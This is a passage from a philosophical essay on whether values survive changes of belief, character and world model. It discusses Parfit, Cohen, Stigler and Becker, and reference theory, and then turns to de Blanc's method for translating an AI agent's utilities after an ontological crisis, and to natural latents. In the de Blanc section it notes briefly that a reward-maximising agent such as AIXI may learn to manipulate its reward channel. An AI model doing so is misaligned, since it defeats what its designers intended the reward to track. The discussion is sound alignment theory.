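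But the charge of changing the topic does not apply to a person who openly gives up one value for another, like the man who exchanged honour for honesty. The charge is strongest when somebody still wants the original answer. The person who asked about knowledge is still puzzled after hearing about the new concept, but after a complete change of value there may be nobody left who misses the warmth. Kocurek also disputes that replacing a concept always changes the topic.

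At most, then, Strawson gives a person reason to be honest about having dropped a value. In *Rescuing conservatism* (2011), the political philosopher G. A. Cohen comes closer to giving a reason to keep it. He defends a bias towards keeping what has value, even when something more valuable could replace it. According to a review of *Finding Oneself in the Other*, the collection that includes the paper, Cohen has several grounds for this bias. A thing can have personal value through its relationships to people, as a grandmother's ring does, or particular value as the very thing it is. There are also some things we should accept as given rather than treat as material to shape.

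Cohen is mainly concerned with particular value. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, quotes Cohen's example of someone who destroys a fine statue to make a slightly better one. Cohen thinks that anyone who happily does this mistreats the first statue by treating it as a mere "vessel of aesthetic value", caring only about how much beauty there is when they should care about the statue itself.

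Cohen was writing about valuable things, such as statues and colleges, not people's attitudes to them. His argument applies to an agent's values only if we regard the agent's caring as a valuable thing that already exists. This is plausible in some cases. A man has spent forty years listening for the birds in one wood. If he would trade this love for a slightly finer love of opera, he seems to value it only for its refinement, and that is a mistake. Unlike the agent in the table, he has a reason to keep the value that does not depend on what keeping it will produce.

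However, the argument protects only what is worth keeping. It gives a bigot no reason to keep his contempt for his neighbours, so we have to judge a value on its merits before we know whether Cohen's bias applies to it. Even when the bias applies, other considerations can outweigh it, because Cohen does not treat it as absolute.

Nebel raises several difficulties for Cohen, and most of them also apply here. We have no reason to preserve a sandcastle forever, and a child's passion for dinosaurs may likewise be good to have for just a year. Nor do we have reason to prolong a pleasant sensation when a better one could replace it. Nebel's most telling case is All Souls College in Oxford, which Cohen was fond of. Suppose the college admits undergraduates, hosts birthday parties for small children and becomes a Christian rock label. If it still has some value in its new form, Cohen's principle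 favours preserving that form and gives no support to restoring the old one. Likewise, once a new value has replaced an old one, the principle would protect the new value, so a person who wants his original value back needs some other argument.

Other versions of this conservatism also fail to show that the original value must persist. According to Nebel, Samuel Scheffler thinks that we have reason to preserve valuable things that we ourselves value. This would explain why the bird lover should keep going to his wood, but only as long as he values the birds. Nebel prefers a version that applies to things whose lives or existence can go well or badly for them. That includes the birds and the Russian's peasants, but not a value such as a love of warmth, because nothing is good or bad for a value.

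### Whether the view forbids learning

The main objection to the view is that it would forbid learning and moral progress. Suppose a magistrate in the 1780s sends debtors to prison and believes that justice demands it. A friend lends him a pamphlet against the practice. He will imprison 100 debtors over the next few years if he doesn't read it, and 10 if he does. If what he values is imprisoning debtors, he should reason like the agent that values warmth, burn the pamphlet unread, and avoid friends who might persuade him.

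Defenders of the view reply that the objection misdescribes his value. He valued doing what is right, whatever that turned out to be, and he believed that imprisoning debtors was right. The pamphlet changes that belief, not his value. Bostrom draws the same distinction when he considers why humans often seem happy to let their values drift. We may not know precisely what our values are, and we want our beliefs about them to change as we learn more about ourselves. He contrasts this with changing the values themselves, as when someone who doesn't much like children decides to have one because she predicts that she will come to value the child for its own sake.

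Parfit's discussion of changes of mind supports the reply. When someone loses a desire because he has rejected the judgement it depended on, he can plausibly ignore the desire. The magistrate need not feel torn between his new view and his old desire to lock up the debtors. Before his view changes, he also doesn't need to adopt whatever his later self will believe. As Parfit says, if he could predict a particular change and thought his later self would be wiser about it, he would in effect have changed his mind already. He reads the pamphlet because he doesn't know what it will show him.

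The reply creates a problem for the young Russian. If his value is only to do what is right, whatever that is, he may come to believe at fifty that property is sacred and keep the land in the name of the same value. His wife's promise would then have protected only his earlier opinion about what is right. He evidently thinks such a change would be a corruption, and Parfit allows that some changes of mind are, but the young Russian cannot use so general a value to identify which ones.

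### Caring about what is right as such

Michael Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994) contains an argument that raises another problem for the reply. Smith asks why a good person's motives change when her moral judgements do. Suppose she has always meant to vote for one party, and a friend convinces her that it would be right to vote for the other. If she is a good person, she will now be motivated to do so. One explanation is that she has a standing desire to do what is right, under that description, and her friend has told her what would satisfy it.

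Smith thinks this explanation misdescribes good people, who care directly about honesty, fairness, and how their children and friends are doing. Someone whose only underived desire was to do what is right, and who cared about these things only because they were right, would have what Smith calls a moral fetish. He compares this person to a man in Bernard Williams's example who can save either his wife or a stranger. Williams says the man has "one thought too many" if he is motivated by the thought that she is his wife and that in such situations it is permissible to save one's wife.

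According to the defence against the charge of forbidding progress, the magistrate's value survived because he always cared about rightness. If Smith is right, that is the wrong value to preserve. If rightness was the magistrate's only basic value, he cared about creditors and debtors only as occasions for doing right. If he also cared about them directly, some of those direct concerns may have changed, in which case an original value did not persist.

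James Dreier proposed in 2000 that a good person might have a second-order desire to want whatever is right. She can then love her friends directly, while the second-order desire stays in the background and leads her to revise her other desires when she decides they are mistaken. This seems a fair picture of many conscientious people, and there is nothing fetishistic about it. But it weakens the view that the original value must persist, because the desires she revises are values too, and on Dreier's picture she may replace them, provided that a more general concern persists and supports the change.

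A defender can often avoid Smith's objection by choosing a less general value. The magistrate may have always cared that people not suffer needlessly, but believed that prison did debtors little harm until he read the pamphlet's description of children growing up in the cells. His concern for suffering is direct, and it persists while his verdict on the prisons changes. Much of what we call moral progress may work like this, when people discover that someone they had overlooked can be hurt in the same ways they can. But some progress involves no such discovery, as when a man who has always known that animals feel pain comes to care about them for the first time. If only a wish to do right persisted in him, Smith's objection applies again.

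### Tastes that never change

If a value is held in general terms, the determined interpreter could again say that the lawyer had wanted a meaningful life all along. Parfit quotes Thomas Nagel's example of a young man who values sex, spontaneity and risk, but expects to value security, status and wealth in twenty years. He may refuse to give those future values any weight because he thinks them worthless. Or he may treat both sets of values as preferences under a higher principle, "Live in the life-style of your choice," which would survive any change in him.

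The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker turned this kind of redescription into a method. In "De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum" (1977), they proposed that economists treat tastes as stable over time and similar across people, and explain changes in behaviour by changes in prices and incomes. They worried that an economist who could appeal to a change of taste whenever behaviour changed would be able to explain anything.

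One of Stigler and Becker's examples is a person who listens to more and more good music. They say she has always valued *music appreciation*, which she produces from her own time and skill, even though she seems to be acquiring a taste for the music. In a simplified form, her utility is U(M, Z), where M is music appreciation and Z is everything else she values. M depends on t, the hours she spends listening, and on S, the skill she has built up by listening in the past. As S grows, a given amount of appreciation takes her less time to produce, so she chooses more of it even though U stays the same.

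The same treatment can make the switch from warmth to light disappear. Suppose that what the agent really values is comfort, and that

comfort = warmth + (s × light),

where s is its skill at enjoying light. Without practice, s is 0.1. If the agent turns its attention to light, s rises to 1. Keeping to warmth then yields 100 + (0.1 × 20), or 102 units of comfort, and turning to light yields 10 + (1 × 500), or 510. By this supposedly constant value, the agent should turn to light at once. The figures for warmth and light are the ones in the table, where the old goal rejected the change. The redescription has produced approval simply by crediting the agent with a different goal.

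If defenders of the view can describe values this way, then the magistrate who reads a pamphlet and the people who take the drug all count as having kept their values, and the view rules out nothing. An interpreter who can always assume that tastes stayed constant is as unconstrained as an economist who can always assume that they changed.

Stigler and Becker can accept this freedom more easily than a philosopher can, because they wanted to predict how behaviour responds to costs. For that purpose, it need not matter whether the listener ever cared about something called music appreciation. It matters a great deal for the view that the original value must persist. A general value can account for a change only if the agent already cared about it for its own sake, it guided the agent's choices before the change, and it would not survive every change.

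Comfort fails this test for the lovers of warmth, because they would have turned down comfort in a cold world. The magistrate's concern about suffering may pass the test. Before he saw the pamphlet, a friend could have asked him whether he would still send debtors to prison if he learned that it ruined their children. If he had hesitated, that would be evidence that he already cared about something more than locking them up.

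When the young Russian asked for his wife's promise, she could similarly have asked whether she should still refuse to let him revoke the document if he came to believe that moneylenders would take the land from the peasants within a year, and that the peasants would be safer as his tenants. If he had said no, he valued the peasants' welfare, and changing his plan later for that reason would not be a loss of his ideals. If he had said yes, he valued their owning the land, even if it left them somewhat worse off. But he may never have considered the question, and then his value at the time may not have been definite enough to settle which later plan would keep it.

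## The view that continuity matters more than strict sameness

If the young Russian's value was too indefinite to settle which later plan would keep it, demanding a yes or no may be a mistake. Suppose that at fifty he gives the peasants half the estate and farms the rest with them, sharing the profits. He has neither kept his ideals intact nor abandoned them. On a middle view, how much of his old value remains in the new one and how he got from one to the other matter more than whether the two are strictly the same.

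### Connectedness and continuity

The middle view takes its main distinction from Parfit's work on persons. Parfit begins with direct links between a person's mind at one time and at another, as when she remembers an experience, carries out an intention, or still has an old desire. *Psychological connectedness* consists of such links and comes in degrees. A woman today may have thousands of links to herself yesterday but far fewer to herself on some day twenty years ago. Connectedness is strong when the number of links from one day to the next is at least half the number in the lives of nearly all actual people. *Psychological continuity* consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. The woman may remember nothing of her tenth birthday and still be continuous with the girl who had it, because on every day since she has remembered a good deal of the day before.

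In an earlier essay, *Later selves and moral principles*, Parfit (1973) argues that the facts behind personal identity come in degrees, even though whether someone is the same person seems to be a yes-or-no question. He compares these facts to kinship. All our relatives are equally our relatives in one sense, but a remote cousin is less close than a parent. Sometimes the yes-or-no question has no answer. Suppose a club stops meeting, and years later some of its members start a club with the same name and rules. If no rule or law settles whether this is the old club, Parfit calls the question *empty*, because we can know everything that happened without answering it. Whether a value is the same may also be an empty question, for instance when nothing settles what people's old word for it referred to.

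Parfit uses an imaginary operation to argue that identity is not what matters. Surgeons divide a dying man's brain and put each half into a new body. Two people wake up, each with his memories, character and plans. He can't be both, since they are two people, and nothing favours one over the other, so he seems to be neither. But if only one transplant had worked, we would have said that he survived, and a second success can hardly make the outcome as bad as death. Parfit concludes that the man's relation to each of the two contains everything that matters in ordinary survival, even though that relation is not identity.

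### From persons to values

A value can divide too. A man loves nature, by which he has always meant wild animals and the untouched places where they live. When deer begin to strip a forest bare, he wants the deer left in peace and the forest kept as it was. These two concerns now call for opposite policies. They cannot both be identical to his old value, and there is no better reason to identify it with one than with the other. Yet his old value has not simply disappeared, because if only one of the concerns had developed from it, people would have said that he still loved nature.

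But the argument from division is weaker for values than for persons. David Lewis replied to Parfit that there were two people all along, who shared everything until the operation. This is a surprising claim about a person, but it is much less surprising to say that the nature lover always had two values and never noticed because they had never conflicted. If so, both values have survived, and his case gives us no reason to think that sameness is unimportant.

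A simpler case supports the middle view better. Suppose the people who love warmth must take one of two drugs. One would leave them caring only about warm houses, and the other only about light. They would choose the first, since more of the world would then stay warm. They can prefer it even if neither drug would preserve strictly the same value.

Parfit's account needs several changes before it can apply to values. Memory gets most of the attention in debates about persons, but it hardly matters for values. A man with amnesia may love music as he always did, and a nurse may remember exactly why she took up nursing but no longer care about her patients. An earlier value is linked to a later one when the same things satisfy both, the agent cares about those things for the same reasons, and both values lead to the same choices.

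Counting links is also less helpful for values. Parfit can require "at least half" the normal number of links because a person has thousands of them over a day, and we can tell what number is normal from other people's lives. A value has only a few parts, and one of them may matter more than all the others together. Suppose a patient wants her doctor to tell her the truth, kindly and in plain words. Years later she wants to hear something comforting instead, still kindly and in plain words. Much of the old value remains, but it no longer includes the truth. Any measure of overlap has to weight the parts, and the weights should presumably reflect what mattered most to her before the change.

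Parfit thinks that counting connections is too crude even for persons. He imagines that hypnosis rids him of his untidiness, his laziness, his fear of flying, his addiction to nicotine, and all his memories of a wretched life. He would be much less connected to his past, and he would be glad. How much he values his relation to a future person depends partly on how connected they are and partly on what he thinks of that person's features. If the same is true of values, someone facing a change has to ask what she thinks of the parts she would lose, as well as how much she would keep, so the middle view still needs a form of endorsement.

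The last difference is how the change comes about. Parfit describes a narrow criterion of personal identity on which a radical change of character preserves continuity if the person brought it about deliberately, or if it came from growing older or responding naturally to experience, but not if it came from direct tampering with the brain. But he does not think the cause matters much. By analogy, artificial eyes that gave a blind man reliable visual experiences would be as good as sight, whether or not we called it seeing.

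How a value changed seems to matter most when the later value only partly matches the earlier one. If brainwashers erased a man's love of the birds in his wood and replaced it overnight with an exactly similar love, he could complain about the brainwashers, but he would care for the birds just as well. When the later value differs from the earlier one, we want to know where the difference came from. The magistrate who stopped sending debtors to prison because he learned what it did to their children corrected his conduct in light of a concern he already had. If a blow on the head had made him equally lenient, his old concerns would have had no part in the change.

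### Learning to value something

The philosopher Agnes Callard describes another route in *Aspiration* (2018). One of her examples is a student who takes a music appreciation class because she wants to come to love classical music. She doesn't love it yet, so she cannot fully see what is good about it, and she may have to promise herself some chocolate to stay awake through a symphony. Callard calls such a student's reasons *proleptic*. Part of each reason is something she can grasp now, such as the chocolate or her admiration for a teacher, and the other part stands in for the value she has not yet grasped. She knows her present reasons fall short. A classmate who only wants a good grade will be satisfied with one, but she will think the class has failed if a good grade is all she gets from it.

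Stigler and Becker would say a woman learning to appreciate music has valued music appreciation all along and is becoming better at producing it. On Callard's account, she is acquiring a value she did not have, and her effort makes sense in light of that value.

What the student cared about before the class overlaps little with what she loves at forty. But Parfit counts the link between an intention and the act that carries it out as a direct connection, and when she listens to a string quartet for its own sake, she is doing what she set out to become able to do. Aspiration can therefore connect a late value directly to an early state of mind that had little of the same content. The lawyer who came to live for her daughter had this kind of connection if she had been trying to become a devoted mother, but not if she came to love the child without trying to.

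Such a link does not guarantee a good result, since a recruit may set out to learn ruthlessness from a gang leader and succeed. The link also leaves some doubt about what counts as success. The student might end up loving only opera, or loving the company of people who love music. Because she understood her goal poorly at the start, we may not be able to tell from her intention which outcome would have fulfilled it.

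### More than one kind of continuity

Critics accuse philosophers who revise concepts of changing the subject, so these philosophers have had to decide which kinds of continuity matter. In *Topic Continuity in Conceptual Engineering and Beyond*, McPherson and Plunkett (2021) ask what it would be most useful to mean by "topic continuity". Some topics are so general that they survive almost any change, so McPherson and Plunkett ask about the topic tied to the particular word being revised.

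They list several dimensions of continuity, all of which come in degrees:

- **Communication:** whether people still understand one another, avoid merely verbal disputes, and can use the word to report what earlier speakers thought.
- **Representation:** whether the word keeps its content and still lets people talk about what mattered to them when they used it before.
- **Inference:** whether people go on drawing the same conclusions from statements that contain the word.

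The interests of the people in a conversation determine how much each dimension counts and how much continuity they need to say without qualification that the topic is the same.

McPherson and Plunkett's case study is Railton's proposal to redefine the word "good". Under his definition, roughly, something is good for a person if that person's fully informed and rational self would want him to want it, as with Lonnie and the clear fluids. They imagine two possible results of adopting this definition. In the first, people communicate smoothly, but the word no longer guides their deliberation as it used to. In the second, the word still guides deliberation, but conversations often break down. People who mainly want help in deciding how to live could truly say that only the second result keeps the topic, while people who mainly need to discuss plans and coordinate could truly say the same of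 the first.

Guidance matters more for values than for words, since a value that guided no choices would hardly be a value. Communication matters mainly when people hold a value together, as members of a profession may. McPherson and Plunkett are cautious about extending their account beyond revising words. A historian who asks whether earlier thinkers shared a topic with John Rawls may get one answer if the topic is justice and another if it is how to organise basic institutions. The same difficulty arises with values, and often there is no word to start from, because people can care about things they have no name for.

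McPherson and Plunkett also insist that keeping the topic is only one aim among others. If contempt is part of a slur's meaning, as some theories hold, people who reclaim the slur and give it a decent meaning do well partly because they break with the old topic. Similarly, a bigot who comes to respect his neighbours is better off without much continuity.

Huetter-Almerigi (2022) argues in *Do you value topic-continuity?* that how much continuity to seek can be a practical and moral question. She contrasts two philosophers who both want to improve the language of politics. Sally Haslanger would keep words such as "marriage" while changing what they mean, so that people can still coordinate with one another. Rachel Sterken thinks confusion is sometimes useful because it makes speakers reflect on their words. A man whose values are changing has a similar choice. He can tell his friends that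 he stands for much the same things as before, or he can announce a break so that they stop relying on him.

### Which part has gone

Work in the ethics of technology can help identify which kind of continuity is lost when a value changes. People may use a dam or a computer system for decades while their values change, and in *Design for value change*, van de Poel (2018) proposed a taxonomy of such changes to help designers. In *Understanding value change*, van de Poel (2022) says that new values can arise in a society, and that how people understand a value, how important it is, and how many people hold it can all change. Designers also have to watch for changes in a value's *specification*, the concrete requirements that people derive from it.

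Suppose a village has always valued hospitality, which it understands as feeding any stranger who arrives.

| Kind of change | The village afterwards | What lives on |
|---|---|---|
| New value | It also wants privacy, which it had never cared about. | Hospitality as before, but with a rival |
| Shifted priority | It puts privacy first whenever the two conflict. | The same idea of hospitality, with less influence on choices |
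| Changed conception | It takes hospitality to mean entertaining friends well. | The word and some of the conduct |
| Changed specification | It pays an inn to feed every stranger. | The idea of hospitality and its importance |

TU Delft's *How to incorporate changing values in new technology?* gives a real case of the first kind. As fake news and political polarisation spread on online platforms, truth and harm prevention became new values in decisions about which messages to allow.

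The change of specification seems the mildest, although a villager who had enjoyed strangers' company at his table might disagree. A shifted priority can be much more serious than it looks. If privacy always takes priority over hospitality, the villagers may keep the same idea of hospitality but never feed a guest. Comparing the content of the old and new values would then miss most of the loss.

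Some psychologists would describe every change of value as a shift in priority. According to van de Poel, Shalom Schwartz's influential theory recognises ten basic values that all humans share, so no new value can appear and only their relative importance can change. On that theory, people who change always keep the content of their values, but some value loses influence over what they do.

A society's values can also change while those of its members stay the same. Van de Poel discusses research suggesting that people form their values mainly before adulthood, in which case a society's values would change largely as one generation replaces another. Conversely, a practice can continue without much endorsement. Surveys in countries such as Sudan and Burkina Faso found low support for female genital cutting although the practice was widespread. People may conform because each wrongly believes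 that the others approve.

### When small steps lead to the opposite

The main objection to the middle view is that a chain of small steps can lead from a value to its opposite. Suppose a newspaper editor begins by caring that her readers learn the truth, even when it is unwelcome. After a source is attacked, she starts to hold back details that could put people in danger. Later she holds back details that would cause needless distress, and then whole stories that would upset her readers and do them no good. By the end of her career, she cares about keeping her readers comfortable and will hide the truth to do it. Each year, her value closely resembles the previous year's. If an unbroken chain were enough, she would have the continuity that the middle view requires.

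Parfit's distinction suggests a reply. He points out that he could stop loving everyone he now loves without any break in psychological continuity, and that he would greatly regret it. When he first defines the two relations, he says that connectedness is more important. Later in the book he ranks neither above the other, but he still rejects the idea that only continuity matters. A defender of the middle view can likewise require each value in the chain to overlap directly with the original, as well as with the one just before it. The editor's final value fails this test because it has lost the concern for truth.

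One problem with the requirement is that a test of overlap can treat very different changes alike. A bigot who comes to respect his neighbours over thirty years may end up as far from his starting point as the editor does from hers. A defender can say, as McPherson and Plunkett do about topics, that a break in continuity is sometimes worth having. But then continuity is only one consideration, and it isn't the most important one in the bigot's case.

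Someone also has to decide which value counts as the original. Few people would measure Parfit's later values against his early ambition to be a poet. The editor at thirty may already care about very different things than she did at fifteen. Measuring from thirty makes sense if she took over the newspaper then and her readers began to rely on her, but that reason comes from her responsibilities and could not be found in the history of her values alone.

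One could avoid a threshold by letting concern vary with the degree of overlap. In his 1973 essay, Parfit assumes that when a morally important fact holds to a lesser degree, we can more plausibly claim that it matters less, and in extreme cases not at all. He suggests that a convict who is now only weakly connected to himself at the time of the crime may deserve less punishment. Similarly, the less of an old value someone keeps, the less weight her old commitments might have. This works when the response can also come in degrees, as a prison sentence can, but not when it is all or nothing, as when a reader must either renew his subscription to the editor's newspaper or cancel it.

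If people do need a threshold, they may disagree about who should set it. The editor would have demanded a lot of overlap before the change but would accept little afterwards. McPherson and Plunkett would let the interests of everyone in the conversation decide, and they admit that this gives some power to people with bad interests. A racist could insist that a revised word keeps its topic only if it still encourages racist conclusions. They reply that this does little harm, because a proposal can keep the topic and still be unacceptable. This reply becomes weaker as the middle view gives more weight to continuity, because whoever sets the threshold then has more influence over which changes people accept.

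The young Russian tried to set the threshold himself by telling his wife that without his ideals he would no longer exist. Parfit compares talk of a new self to a historian's decision about where to end the Middle Ages in England. We can partly choose when to talk this way, but the wife cannot choose what she believes about how her husband has changed. Even if she knows exactly which ideals he has kept, she still has to decide whether they are enough for him to be able to release her from the promise.

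## What could make a reinterpreted value the same value

The young Russian's wife can at least compare two plans for the same fields and the same peasants. After an ontology change, a comparison this definite may not be possible, because the old value may concern things that the new picture of the world does not contain. Anyone who claims that a reinterpreted value is still the old one needs a relation between the two that makes the claim true. Writers on AI, language and ethics have described several relations that might make it true, though most were addressing other questions.

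### Translating the old utilities

De Blanc's procedure for an ontological crisis applies to small models of the world. In such a model, the world is in one of a finite number of states, which the agent cannot observe directly. At each step the agent acts, the world moves to a state with some probability, and the agent receives a sensation that depends on that state. The old and new models may have different states, but they have the same actions and sensations.

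The agent has utilities for the old states and needs utilities for the new ones. De Blanc therefore looks for a map from the new model back to the old. For each new state n, the map gives every old state o a probability, f(o given n), which is higher the better o corresponds to n. The utility of a new state is then the average of the old utilities, weighted by these probabilities:

U_new(n) = sum over old states o of f(o given n) × U_old(o)

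De Blanc chooses the map by adding a second one, from old states to new states, and requiring that the two maps together let each model simulate the other. Suppose the agent wants to predict the effect of a step to the left. It could translate its present state from the new model into the old one, work out the effect of the step there, and translate the result back. The result should be as close as possible to the new model's own prediction. The same should hold in the opposite direction, and the maps should also make the two models' predictions about sensations match as closely as possible. De Blanc measures each mismatch by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and looks for the maps with the smallest total divergence.

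He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand on the one at the right end. It can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end, or in between. Then it learns that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc's program started from random maps and improved them by small adjustments. The best of ten runs matched each end, and each square beside an end, to its old counterpart. The new middle square had no counterpart, so the map divided it between the two old inner squares, with probabilities of 0.503 and 0.496. The right end kept its utility of 1 and every other square got 0, as most people would expect.

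The middle square posed no problem because the agent had no interest in it. If the agent had wanted to stand on the second square from the left, the same map would have given the middle square a utility of 0.503. It would be odd to conclude that the agent had always half wanted to stand there, since the number reflects the square's position in the corridor. De Blanc builds the map by comparing only the structure of the two models and applies the agent's utilities afterward, so an agent that hated the second square would have used the same map.

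De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says that it would take too much computation for large models. His program also found several maps that no small adjustment could improve, so what an agent ended up valuing might depend on where the search began. Better programs might fix these problems, but the probabilities for each new state would still have to add up to 1. The agent must therefore match every new state to some mixture of old ones, even a state that resembles none of them.

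An agent could avoid translating its utilities if they concerned only its own sensations, since the list of possible sensations stays the same when its theory of the world changes. De Blanc gives the example of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of a universal agent, which always tries to maximize the values in its reward channel. He rejects this approach because people who build an agent want it to change the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for those changes, which the agent may learn to manipulate.

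### One old value and two maps

The chilli peppers that complicate the rescue of warmth also complicate formal translation. Suppose the people of a village divide their evenings into warm ones, worth 1, and cold ones, worth 0. They have lit a fire and eaten chillies on every warm evening, and done neither on any cold one. Then they learn that a fire speeds up the particles in a room, while a chilli contains a chemical that irritates the nerves. They can now conceive of four kinds of evening, and two maps back to the old model look possible.

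| Evening | Probability of "warm" on the fire map | Probability of "warm" on the chilli map |
|---|---|---|
| Fire and chillies | 1 | 1 |
| Fire only | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Chillies only | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

Because a warm evening has utility 1 and a cold one 0, these probabilities are also the new utilities. For an evening with only chillies, the chilli map gives (0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × 0), or 0.9, and the fire map gives (0.1 × 1) + (0.9 × 0), or 0.1. A villager who can afford firewood or chillies, but not both, will choose differently depending on which map she uses. Yet the two maps give the same utilities to all the evenings that the villagers could tell apart before the discovery.

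De Blanc's rule might distinguish between the maps if the old model included more sensations. Perhaps the villagers expected frost to melt from the windows on warm evenings, which a fire can cause but a chilli cannot. They may also have expected sweating and a burning tongue, which chillies do cause. The rule would then select whichever map gave better predictions overall. But there is no reason a villager's value should follow the larger share of the predictions, since she may have cared most about the frost.

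Her other wishes are better evidence. If she had always wanted her sheep to be warm too, the fire map fits her better, because sheep don't eat chillies. If she had wanted warmth mainly at the table and never minded a draughty bedroom, the chilli map looks more plausible. But she may have had no such wishes, in which case nothing in her old value favours either map.

Arbital suggests another way to decide, which is to ask what someone would have come to value if she had grown up knowing the truth and had not been told to despair about it. This works well for plain warmth, because a child who learned early that heat is motion would probably like warm rooms as much as anyone. But if she learned early that chillies and fires are different, she might like both or only one, depending on the food she grew up with. Her answer would also reflect an upbringing that the actual villager never had.

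Consistency also doesn't determine whether a reinterpreted value is the same value. Arbital compares a person who has erased every feeling about warmth with one who values the motion of particles. Both are consistent, and neither wants to become like the other. Someone still confused about warmth could become either, so Arbital appeals to which outcome she finds more attractive while confused, which is an appeal to her endorsement. She can use de Blanc's formula to work out what she would do under each map and to rule out a map that makes cold evenings worth 1, but she would need another way to choose between fires and chillies.

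### Concepts that carry over between models

It would help if some concepts carried over into any adequate new model, so that nobody had to choose a map. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give conditions under which this happens. A *latent* is something that a model uses to explain observations but that nobody observes directly, such as the bias of a coin. Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X1 and X2, but explain them with different latents. Alice's latent L is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

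- **Mediation:** once we know L, learning about X1 tells us nothing further about X2. In symbols, P(X1, X2 given L) = P(X1 given L) × P(X2 given L).
- **Redundancy:** we can work out L from X1 alone and also from X2 alone.

Temperature is an example. In a gas at equilibrium, we can measure the temperature from either of two well-separated portions. Once we know it, the detailed movements in one portion give us almost no information about those in the other.

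Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's latent is natural, anyone who knows Bob's latent can work out Alice's. They assume only that Bob's latent also satisfies mediation, which means it accounts for everything that connects the two parts, X1 and X2. Each part alone determines Alice's latent, so the parts share the information about it, and Bob's latent must contain everything they share. They also prove that no other kind of latent has this guarantee. Bob could use either X1 or X2 as his latent, and Alice's latent can be recovered in both cases only if each part determines it, which is the redundancy condition.

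The result is robust to small errors. In one example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes the median result, and then repeats the process with the same coin. The two medians usually agree, and someone who saw only the second batch would have about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first median. The theorem guarantees that someone who knew the coin's bias would have at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the first median.

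De Blanc's other agent, which wanted to keep a region at a certain temperature, is therefore better off than it seemed. Its new physics may not include atoms, but if it explains what separate portions of the gas have in common, it contains the information needed to recover the temperature. The probabilities in de Blanc's formula would then be close to 0 or 1, and the agent could transfer its utilities to the new physics with almost no choices to make.

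The theorem does not, however, cover the case that troubles the villagers, an evening with chillies and no fire. As long as chillies never appear without a fire, "warm evening" is a natural latent, because either the hearth or the plates would show whether the evening was warm. But the guarantee requires the old and new models to give the same probabilities to what happens at the hearth and on the plates. The old model gave zero probability to an evening with chillies and no fire, and the new model allows for one.

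Wentworth and Lorell also say that a natural latent does not always exist, even approximately. Nobody has shown that there is one for loyalty or justice. Where one does exist, it fixes the concept but not how an agent feels about it. Two people can have the same concept of temperature while one wants the room hot and the other wants it cold. Natural latents might show that a later agent can still identify what the earlier one valued, but not that it still values that thing.

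### The same thing under a new description

An older approach connects the two values by what they are about. In the 1970s, Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that the word "water" referred to H2O long before anyone had heard of hydrogen. Speakers had fixed the word's reference by using it for samples in lakes and cups, and it applied to anything with the same underlying nature. Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, with a liquid that looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst but has a different chemical composition. He held that this liquid is not water.

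Some philosophers of science adopted this idea because it lets an old theory and a new one be about the same thing. Raatikainen describes the proposal that theories can be compared if their words have the same reference, even if the meanings have changed. By analogy, a reinterpreted value would be the old value if both are directed at the same thing. The people who loved warmth had pointed to fires and summer afternoons and wanted more of whatever those had in common. This turned out to be the motion of particles. Sameness of referent is a form of identity, so unlike resemblance, it cannot fade over a series of small steps.

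This test works well for attachments to particular things. Norton (2017) points out in *Dense and Sparse Meaning Spaces* that Jews, Christians and Muslims describe Jerusalem in ways that rest on contradictory beliefs, yet all refer to the same city. A woman who loved Jerusalem as a Christian and later became a Muslim could love the same city throughout, even though her explanation of why it is holy had changed.

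Ordinary people may not use even the word "water" as Kripke and Putnam say. In *Water is and is not H2O*, Tobia, Newman and Knobe gave 600 people online a story about gold, tigers or water on Twin Earth, and analysed the answers of the 391 who passed both comprehension checks. When the liquid had all the familiar features of water but a different composition, 54% chose the answer that it is water in one sense but ultimately not in another, and 25% said simply that it is not water. When its familiar features differed too, 81% said that it is not water. The two-sense answer was also the most popular for gold and tigers that differed only beneath the surface. People may have chosen it partly because it sounded more thoughtful than a flat yes or no, but the results still suggest that many people have two standards for what counts as water.

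The difference matters more for values than for words. A thirsty traveller on Twin Earth would drink the liquid and lack nothing she wanted, while a chemist who had gone there to collect water would be disappointed. Both use the word "water", and on Putnam's account neither has found any, but only the chemist cares. To apply the test to a value, we must already know whether the person cared about a thing's underlying nature or about what it does for her. The theory of reference does not supply that information, and there may be none to find if she never imagined that something with a different nature could do the same for her.

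A causal theory can also make reference too easy. Hao, in *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms*, reports the charge that a purely causal theory cannot account for words that fail to refer. If "caloric" refers to whatever caused the effects that people explained by caloric, then it always referred to the motion of particles, and nobody was ever wrong to believe in caloric. By the same reasoning, someone who loved God as the cause of the sunrise would have loved the rotation of the Earth all along, which she would be right to deny.

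One remedy is to require a term's referent to fit the old description only where the old theory worked. Rivat (2025), in *How theoretical terms effectively refer*, judges reference in physics within the range over which a theory is accurate. For a value, the corresponding range would be the situations its holder understood fairly well. This would excuse the lovers of warmth for knowing nothing about the interiors of stars. But it doesn't help with fires and chillies, because the two always came together on the evenings the villagers understood.

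Norton explains that a word keeps its reference through a change of theory when there are few similar things it could refer to instead, and that its reference shifts easily when there are many. Suppose we count the coins in a bag by weighing them, and each coin weighs about 5 grams. If they weigh 51 grams in total, we conclude that there are ten, because there can't be 10.2 coins. But if we are trying to pick out a mathematical function, a slight change in the description gives us a different function, because there is always another one close by.

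He applies this to temperature, which the philosopher Paul Feyerabend had used to argue that scientific terms change their meaning. In the older theory, a body in thermal equilibrium is static, and heat never passes by itself from cold to hot. In the theory of moving particles, small fluctuations occur constantly, and heat can occasionally pass from cold to hot. So nothing in the world fits the older concept exactly. On Norton's account, the word can keep its reference despite the error if there is no better candidate for what people called temperature.

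The people who love warmth can draw the same conclusion about their value, but the villagers cannot, because there are two candidates for what they value. So whether a value stays the same may depend on what else exists, as well as on the person who holds it. If there had been no chillies, a villager with exactly the same feelings would have had a definite love of heat.

### Doing the same job

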